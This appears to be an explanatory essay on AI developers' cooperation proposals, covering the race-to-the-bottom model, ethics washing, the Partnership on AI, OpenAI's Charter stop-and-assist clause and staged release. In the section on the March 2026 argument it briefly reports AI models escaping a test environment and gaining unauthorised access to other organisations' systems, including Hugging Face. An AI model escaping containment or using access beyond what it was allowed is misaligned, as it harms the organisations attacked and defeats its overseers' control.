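# Proposals for cooperation norms among AI developers from 2018 to 2020 and their uptake

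## Why AI developers began to discuss cooperation

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers, many of them employed by AI companies, proposed ways for competing developers to avoid cutting corners on safety. They worried that competition would weaken safety and that the ethics principles companies had begun to publish would do little to prevent it. Under the proposals, companies could promise not to race each other, release new models in stages, keep shared records of failures, pay outsiders who found flaws, and allow independent audits. Governments could fund computing power for academics so that they could check companies' claims about their systems. Developers could also meet in the Partnership on AI, an existing forum. Almost none of this was compulsory at the time.

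### The developers in 2018

The two best-known laboratories with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason across a wide range of domains, were DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit in San Francisco. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used public sources to identify 72 projects with that aim active in 2020, and estimated that 70 had been active in 2017. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest; the other two were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne. The list also included laboratories at Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft. About half of the 72 projects belonged to private companies, and the survey found no large government project, so any agreement on safety would have to be mainly between companies.

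Most of the projects showed no public activity on safety, and a few openly dismissed the subject. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), an earlier round of the same work, found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety.

By 2018 these laboratories had built systems much narrower than those they aimed to build. The largest training runs in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an OpenAI analysis from that year, had produced a program that played the board game Go and systems for translation, image recognition and speech recognition. OpenAI's analysts were worried by how fast the computation used to train a single system was growing. It had risen 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of 2017. Yet the hardware for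 the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, which many technology companies could afford. The growth then slowed sharply. A later forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling for the largest runs between 2018 and 2021. But people writing proposals in 2018 and 2019 were working from figures that showed rapid growth.

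### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom can begin when two companies are building the same kind of product and the larger reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company cuts its safety testing to save time, the other falls behind unless it does the same. After a few rounds of cuts, neither has gained on the other, but both products are more dangerous, and both companies would have preferred to keep the testing. A race to the bottom is one kind of collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

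Companies in other industries, such as medicines, also profit from reaching the market early, but not all of these industries race to the bottom. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests the most likely reason is that regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and lost customers make safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them in older industries. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2019. Few rules were aimed at AI, and buyers had no good way to judge how safe a complex system was.

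Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already expressed the same fear mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

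A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, which matters more the greater the enmity, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it was going to win anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(e·n), where e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the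 enmity between the two teams is halved, both choose full safety.

Close rivals matter most when capabilities are public. If the leading team is ahead of the second by a margin ∆, the second can win only by setting its safety more than ∆ below the leader's level, s. This gives it a chance just under s − ∆ of having a working AI of its own. If it doesn't undercut the leader, it can expect (1 − e)·s, its share in the leader's likely success, where e is the enmity between the teams. Undercutting stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than ∆/e, so the leader sets s at ∆/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. With a margin of 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

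Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can increase the risk. In their example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds once the teams learn their capabilities. This conflicts only partly with the later proposals, most of which called for developers to tell each other more. The harmful information in the model concerns capability, while the proposals were mostly for sharing evidence about safety. In practice, a report on how a company tested a system tends to reveal some of both. The paper recommended building trust, merging teams and making agreements that would move everyone away from the dangerous equilibrium, and it noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

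This argument depends on a large prize for coming first. Askell and colleagues admitted that the prize might not exist in AI, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better, and because the race may have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They offered their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases and left open whether a harmful race would happen. The model shows how sensible teams could reach a terrible outcome, but it is not evidence that DeepMind or OpenAI was skimping on safety in 2018.

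### Ethics principles and "ethics washing"

When people asked companies how they would behave, the companies could point to the principles they had published. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) put the number of "AI organizations" with public principles at over 80, naming Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. That figure goes back to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), which counted at least 84 public-private initiatives rather than 84 developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) also counted 84 documents, of which private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and universities, professional societies, international bodies and others the rest. So perhaps twenty companies had principles, and several of those, including a bank and an accountancy firm, were not AI developers in any strong sense.

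Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, fairness in 68 and the avoidance of harm in 60. But Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers meant different things by these words and drew different recommendations from them. Mittelstadt thought the agreement on principles hid political disagreement, and compared AI with medicine, where broad principles do guide conduct. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty. They also have centuries of professional norms, review committees that turn principles into practice, and licensing boards that punish negligence. AI developers had nothing comparable, and their first legal duty was to shareholders.

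No one could enforce the principles either. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the best-known guidelines and asked whether such documents affected decisions in AI work. He answered, "No, most often not". He relied largely on argument, and said that almost nobody had studied how companies put their principles into practice.

Some critics went further and said the weakness was intentional. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) called ethics the "soft" option for governments unable or unwilling to regulate. He described a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved while disclaiming responsibility for a scandal in which it had received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. This was called "ethics washing", which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger defined, in slides shown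 at the European Parliament, as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

Metzinger (2019) was one of 52 experts the European Commission asked to write guidelines for AI. Twenty-three of them came from companies and four were philosophers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of listing uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By March 2019, the text no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

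Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, listed six possible reasons for issuing an ethics document, from real concern for society to heading off stricter laws, but had no systematic way to tell which were at work in a given case. Whatever the motive, outsiders could not check whether a company kept to its principles, and could do little if it did not. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technical checks around a manufacturer, rather than on its publicity about safety. They still saw some use in principles, because a company that publishes them accepts a standard by which others can judge it. They also wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and that a developer could support with evidence.

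### Self-regulation and law

Most of the proposals were forms of industry self-regulation, in which the companies in a trade agree on their own rules and often check compliance themselves. A company that breaks the rules may damage its reputation or lose its membership. A law, by contrast, binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agreed to it, and a regulator or court can impose penalties. Wagner stressed that nobody can go to court merely because a company has broken an ethical promise.

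Supporters of self-regulation argued that governments did not understand AI well enough to regulate it and would stifle it if they tried too early. Askell and colleagues took the first point seriously and added that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. But self-regulation has the same problem it is meant to solve, because each company does best by secretly breaking rules that the others keep.

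Of their two examples from other industries, Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, has a weak reputation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, has a better one, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. If that explanation is right, voluntary rules work best when backed by law. Critics such as Hagendorff feared that in AI, voluntary rules would instead lead legislators to think no law was necessary.

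### Judging uptake

A proposal can gain some uptake without becoming standard practice, so it helps to define levels. The lowest is a pilot, which means that at least one developer or outside group has tried the practice and there is a record of the trial. An announcement is not enough. A practice is routine when most of the leading developers follow it as a matter of course. Leading developers are the few companies training the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The evidence that a practice is routine is repeated conduct, such as the same kind of document appearing with successive major releases. A company policy that promises the practice is weaker evidence.

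A practice is "required by law" if a statute or regulation in force obliges developers to follow it. Bills and pledges to governments do not count. The scope of a law matters, because it may cover only the largest models or only one country. A practice can be both routine and required. It has lapsed if those who adopted it have dropped it, which is easiest to show when they say so or when the responsible body closes. Silence is weaker evidence, because companies do not publish everything they do.

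None of these steps measures success. Ethics principles were about as widely adopted as anything in the field, and new documents continued to appear. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 of them. But *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, cites a test which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had no effect on decisions in software development. That test concerned software in general, not the leading AI laboratories, but it suggests that the number of signatories may not show whether principles change behavior.

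Adoption by most developers may also be the wrong measure of a norm's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster depends only on the winning team's safety level. If four out of five developers follow a practice and the fifth wins by skipping it, the other four's care does not make the winning system safer.

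## The Partnership on AI since 2016

When the first proposals for cooperation appeared in 2018, the largest AI companies already belonged to the same organisation. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (Partnership on AI). DeepMind was a founder alongside Google. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the companies wanted to improve public understanding of AI and agree on best practices.

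Apple joined within months and is also counted as a founder. OpenAI took part early. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, as a director for 2017. Outside groups also joined, including the research institute Data & Society (2017), which studies technology's social effects and thought that a subject surrounded by utopian dreams and dystopian fears needed grounded research. By October 2020 the partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

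Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, told the US Congress that companies should share a forum with their critics because a gap between the people who build AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). Each of the Partnership's working groups therefore had two chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. Lyons also acknowledged that campaign groups struggle to take part in such work, which is often voluntary, and said the Partnership was preparing a programme to support them.

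### Board, money and tenets

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The early board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. Directors approve new members and the overall research strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. Funding comes from foundations and from member companies, which contribute annually and cannot tie their main contributions to particular projects.

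Members of the Partnership on AI "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight *Tenets*. Most are broad aims, such as benefiting as many people as possible and listening to the public. Under the sixth, which comes closest to safety, members will work to make AI research and technology robust, reliable and trustworthy, and will oppose uses that violate international conventions or human rights. Under the eighth, they try to get AI scientists and engineers to cooperate, trust one another and work openly. No tenet obliges a company to test a system before release, share the results with a rival or avoid cutting corners when others do.

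The Partnership cannot fine a member or force it to do anything. The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018) pointed out that membership involves no legally binding promises, and neither the tenets nor the governance rules on the Partnership's website provide for inspections or penalties. The Partnership also has no government regulator behind it, unlike the nuclear industry's institute. Such a forum can still help companies that want to cooperate learn what the others are doing and build some trust, but it does little to reduce the temptation to get ahead of rivals by skimping on safety.

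### The guidance and its users

The Partnership mostly produces written guidance. ABOUT ML, a documentation project, advised developers on what to record about a machine-learning system over its lifetime. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline of its first ten years, it published the main reference document in 2021, and three organisations piloted the approach in 2022: the United Nations' humanitarian office, the accounting-software company Intuit, and Biologit, which makes drug-safety monitoring software. The White House also cited the project in its AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document. None of the three pilots was at a leading developer. The format that later spread among those companies was the model card, which Google researchers had devised separately.

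In 2021 the Partnership also issued norms for publishing AI research responsibly. Meta, formerly Facebook, cited them in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. This is better evidence of use by a leading developer than there is for ABOUT ML, though the citation doesn't show that the norms changed how Meta released the model.

In 2023 the Partnership published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its advice depends on how capable a model is and how openly the developer releases it. Of the Partnership's documents, it is the closest to the worry about racing, since it covers what a company should do before and after releasing a powerful model. It also has the least visible uptake. The Partnership's timeline names users of several other documents but no developer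 that adopted this one. The US standards agency NIST cited the Partnership's 2025 follow-up, a progress report on how model providers were documenting the effects of their models after release.

The clearest example of uptake is a framework, also from 2023, for synthetic media (images, sound and video made with AI). It began with ten supporters. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), eighteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, eventually submitted case studies of how they applied it. The organisations were reporting on themselves, but writing a case study takes more effort than signing a set of principles. Google DeepMind also adopted recommendations on hiring the workers who label and check training data. A company can follow either document without delaying its next model, which may be why more companies adopted them than the deployment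 guidance.

Some of the Partnership's influence came through work that others continued. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, began there in 2020. Staff member Jingying Yang helped host the first workshop behind Brundage and colleagues' report on verifiable claims, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020).

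### Baidu's entry and exit

The Chinese search company Baidu joined in October 2018. This mattered because the founding companies were all American or American-owned, and an understanding among them would do little about a race with Chinese companies. The Partnership called this step "the beginning of PAI's entrance into China", in a statement quoted in AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018).

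Baidu had left by June 2020. The stated reason was financial, and Lyons said Baidu hoped to return the following year. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) cast doubt on that reason. Wired estimated from the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members that each company paid in the low to middle six figures. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. Companies do cut small expenses in bad years, as 2020 was for many, but politics may have mattered more. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Wired that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined.

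No other Chinese company had joined by then, and the 2025 partner list includes neither Baidu nor any other Chinese developer. Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, joined in 2025. It researches AI safety and advises leading AI companies, according to the Partnership's announcement, but does not compete with them. This suggests that the Partnership can include Chinese experts, though Baidu, the only Chinese developer to join, stayed less than two years.

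### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. The first of the two main reasons in its letter was that membership had not worked. Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically.

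Access Now also objected to the kind of advice that a body with such varied members could give. It wanted human rights assessments and firm prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, but the members disagreed too widely for the Partnership to support these. The disagreement was predictable. When Access Now joined, its post *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* already said that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

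Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Its accounts support her on the timing, since it spent $0.8 million in 2017 and $3.0 million in 2018, compared with more than $7 million in 2019. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, or realistic fake videos. She said that work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. Outsiders therefore could not check this claim, even though the Partnership's own staff had just helped write a report on verifiable claims.

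Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the 2025 list. The list gives no dates or reasons, so their absence is weak evidence of a wider protest. It still includes the American Civil Liberties Union, which has also campaigned against facial recognition, and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the large technology companies.

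### The criticism of company money

Access Now did not accuse the companies of buying the Partnership's conclusions, but other critics came closer to doing so. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) relays the account of Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and collaborated with the Partnership. Ochigame saw its recommendations on criminal justice as having "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". The charge, as the paper explains it, was that the Partnership had reduced political questions, such as whether courts should use algorithms at all, to technical ones about how well the algorithms worked. This is a more specific form of the ethics-washing complaint, and it doesn't depend on bad faith, because a forum that looks for recommendations its funders can accept will tend to prefer technical improvements to bans.

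In reply, the Partnership points to its rules, under which companies hold no majority on the board, directors cannot dictate findings, and nobody can use the main corporate contributions to buy a particular project's conclusion. These rules offer real protection against direct interference, but less against a company that is free to leave and take its whole contribution with it. The Partnership could not easily have ignored that risk. According to ProPublica's figures, it spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023.

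The Partnership's record on controversial uses of AI is mixed. It opposed algorithms that help courts decide whether to hold people before trial, and in 2020 it argued against PATTERN, a tool that federal prisons were using to help choose prisoners for early release. On facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold, it published educational material and took no position. Lyons said the Partnership chose case by case where it could do the most good. The contrast fits the critics' account, but it also fits a simpler one, that a body working by consensus stays silent where its members disagree most. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not easily tell which account was right.

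Leaving also has a drawback for critics. If the campaign groups left, the companies would still meet, with nobody present to object. Lyons had argued in her testimony that companies acting alone are poorly placed to judge how their systems affect other people. This argument for staying is persuasive as long as the companies sometimes change course in response to criticism, but Access Now said it had not seen them do so.

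### Members and work in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has continued to grow, from 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024 (Partnership on AI, *Annual report 24*, 2025) to more than 150 in over 20 countries by July 2026 (Partnership on AI, *Responsible AI Takes Shape*, 2026). Its finances have recovered somewhat. In 2024 it had its first surplus since 2018, receiving $9.0 million and spending $8.4 million. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 grant to the Partnership that runs for just over three years from 2025.

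OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are on the partner list for 2025, and Helen King of Google DeepMind joined the board that year. Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the list. Safety is now one of several programmes, alongside labour, human connection and the use of AI in large companies. Its 2025 reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) include a framework for deciding when to monitor them for failures in real time. The Partnership also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

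Leading developers show little public sign of bringing their hardest safety questions to the Partnership. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Frontier Model Forum, a narrower body for the most capable models, in July 2023. At the Partnership's forum in Geneva in July 2026, speakers discussed call-centre wages, workers' influence over AI and the cost of attending international meetings. The event's published summary doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or competition between developers. Companies may say more in private working groups, but none of the Partnership's guidance since 2023 shows rivals agreeing on conditions for releasing a model.

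At the same forum the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their actions and the results, and an annual report on whether those actions have been effective. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," said Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, in a press release on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. "What it lacks is proof." The hub will open to the public in spring 2027, and organisations choose whether to contribute and what to submit. The early contributors the Partnership named were BBC StoryWorks, which makes films for paying clients, and a series on AI from the think tank New America.

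## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter promised that if another developer was about to build AGI first and deserved to, OpenAI would stop competing with that developer and help it. OpenAI made this promise on its own, and no tenet of the Partnership on AI requires a member to drop out of a race. The promise later became known as the stop-and-assist commitment.

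### The clause

In the Charter, OpenAI was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate ...". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

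OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Presumably a value-aligned project aims for AGI to benefit everyone, and a safety-conscious one takes enough care to prevent disasters. A project would have to be both to qualify, which would exclude a well-meaning but careless team or a careful team working for a dictator.

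Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race suggests why such a promise could help. If one of two teams drops out to help the other, the remaining team is certain to win and gains nothing by cutting corners, so it chooses full safety. The promise might also encourage rivals to be careful, since only a careful one could expect OpenAI's help. But the model also suggests that stepping aside would do the most good when a company is a close second, and a company in that position has the least reason to step aside because it has the most reason to think it can still win.

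OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore planned to compete hard until the conditions for stopping were met, so the promise depended heavily on recognising when that had happened.

### What applying it would take

The Charter names no outside referee, so OpenAI itself would judge the rival. Since October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards. One oversees the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and the other oversees the for-profit public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) that the charity controls. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the arrangement's first year, nine of the charity's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

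The charity has a lot of money at stake too. It received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, warned that this could lead the charity to favour speed over caution. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which might discourage directors from agreeing to stop competing.

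Even an impartial judge would find it difficult to estimate the odds. Forecasters would have to agree on what counts as "most economically valuable work" and know about systems that rivals had not released. Rivals have good reason to keep that information secret, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such information about capability could make a race more dangerous.

"Assist" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over computing power and OpenAI's models. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object to a pact between two of the largest companies in the field. Stopping has also become much more expensive. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory and could have moved its researchers to another project. By 2026 it had customers and investors. The Charter doesn't specify whether OpenAI would have to stop selling products or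 only stop trying to build AGI.

The promise fails completely if two companies each think the other unsafe. Each could make the promise in good faith, conclude that the other did not qualify, and keep racing without breaking its word. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the laboratories are in much this position. He says they race because they fear one another, and each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". This is his interpretation of public statements by executives and researchers, but it fits the incentives. An independent body that both companies trusted could in principle resolve this by judging which was safer.

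### The argument of March 2026

In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI should stop competing because it had met the condition in its own Charter. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now forecast AGI in roughly two years, and OpenAI's models trailed those of Anthropic and Google in public rankings.

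The text of the clause does not support so firm a conclusion, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive does not predict who will build it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years and that, if so, Anthropic and Google each have a 40% chance of being first. Each then has only a 32% chance of building it first within two years, although both are ahead of OpenAI. The clause can also be read more loosely, as requiring only that a rival be ahead of OpenAI and more likely than not to succeed within two years, even if OpenAI might still overtake it. The argument is stronger on that reading.

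The rankings are also weak evidence because they compare released models, and a lead in those may have little to do with who is closest to AGI.

The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious, which capability rankings do not measure. The leading companies would easily qualify on their stated aims. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which promise to benefit humanity. Their conduct is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this arguably the most serious incident of its kind, but noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Someone at OpenAI could cite the unauthorised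 access by Anthropic's models as a reason to disqualify Anthropic.

OpenAI could also disagree, because it had said only that a typical trigger "might be" the two-year test. The argument therefore did not show that the promise already applied, but it did show that a situation which seemed remote in 2018 had become close enough for OpenAI to owe the public an explanation of how it would decide.

Later in the year Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, AGI was well within the two-year window, but OpenAI might build it first, and then the promise would not apply. OpenAI would also never have to step aside as long as it believed it was about to build AGI first.

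### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to assist a rival is not among them. The nearest passage is under resilience, where Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker than the 2018 promise because OpenAI would cooperate for a while and then carry on, and Altman did not say what would trigger the cooperation or how OpenAI would decide who deserved help.

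In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles*, Desmarais (2026) compared the new document with the Charter and noticed that it omitted the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. The evidence did not establish the subheading's claim that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since Altman had neither withdrawn the Charter nor mentioned the clause. He had also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and quietly dropping the Charter's best-known promise would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

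In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. But the Charter was still on its website in August, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September with the promise intact. The group noted that OpenAI had publicly indicated little about how it now regarded the promise. It asked the company to say, in its first annual report on its mission, whether it still stood by the promise and what it had done to prepare for it.

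### Legal force

The clause had some legal support before the restructuring. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the business, and did not mention keeping the Charter.

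Both sides in the dispute that followed relied on the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the charity's mission, and cited the Charter as evidence that competitive and financial goals came second. In a letter defending its plans to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) quoted the Charter as the statement of its mission.

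The attorneys general let the restructuring proceed in return for a series of commitments. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's wording is stronger. According to Delaware News (2025), the company's commitment to the mission includes using the Charter's principles to carry it out. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

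These agreements have some legal force. Disputes under the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. California could probably sue if OpenAI took the Charter down. It would have a harder time if OpenAI left the Charter up but ignored the clause, because a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised to do and when. OpenAI must warn the attorney general 21 days before certain changes, such as adopting a new mission, but changes to the Charter are not among them. A rival could not easily sue for the promised help, since the agreement applies only to its two parties.

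Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. Even including it there might not be enough, since as of May 2025 no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

The best legal argument for the clause may be another provision of the agreement, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If stepping aside for a safer rival counts as such an issue, the directors could not refuse merely because it would cost investors money. But OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets the phrase. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice,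 though delaying one's own model is a much smaller step than helping a competitor to finish first.

No court has settled what the promise means. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and others, alleging that they had abandoned its founding mission. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the verdict did not address the questions about the mission that were central to the case.

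California later sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The case may show how willing the state is to sue OpenAI over safety, but it is unlikely to settle whether OpenAI must ever help a rival.

### Other developers

No other leading developer appears to have made a similar promise. Some have promised to pause their own work if it became too dangerous, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Neither involves helping a competitor win. There is no public record of OpenAI applying its promise or preparing an agreement with a rival.

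## Staged release and model documentation since 2018

Two months before OpenAI published its Charter, 26 researchers asked AI developers to consider publishing less of their work. OpenAI responded with staged release, in which a developer releases larger versions of a model over time, or gives access to more groups of users, so that people can study its harms before access widens. Also in 2018, two other groups of researchers proposed standard documents for describing datasets and models. A company can adopt either practice without dropping out of a race, so both are much smaller commitments than the Charter's promise.

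### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might soon use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Its authors came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and OpenAI. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on. They also recommended borrowing methods from fields such as computer security and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion.

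At the time, AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code. This helped others check and extend the work, but it also gave tools to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or not publish at all. In computer security, people who find a flaw in important software often keep it quiet until the maker has had time to fix it. AI developers might likewise assess risks before publishing, or share some results only with trusted organisations. They might also offer "central access", which lets customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

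The group didn't recommend any of these arrangements outright. It worried that companies would use safety as an excuse to protect a commercial lead, and asked anyone who published less to publicly explain why.

The group left races between developers out of its scope, but withholding research is also a collective action problem. A laboratory that withholds a result gives up credit and outside help, and achieves little if a rival publishes the same result a month later.

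### The release of GPT-2

A year later, OpenAI tried withholding a model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word in a text and can therefore write). GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages and could often produce several coherent paragraphs. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2018 report, co-wrote the announcement.

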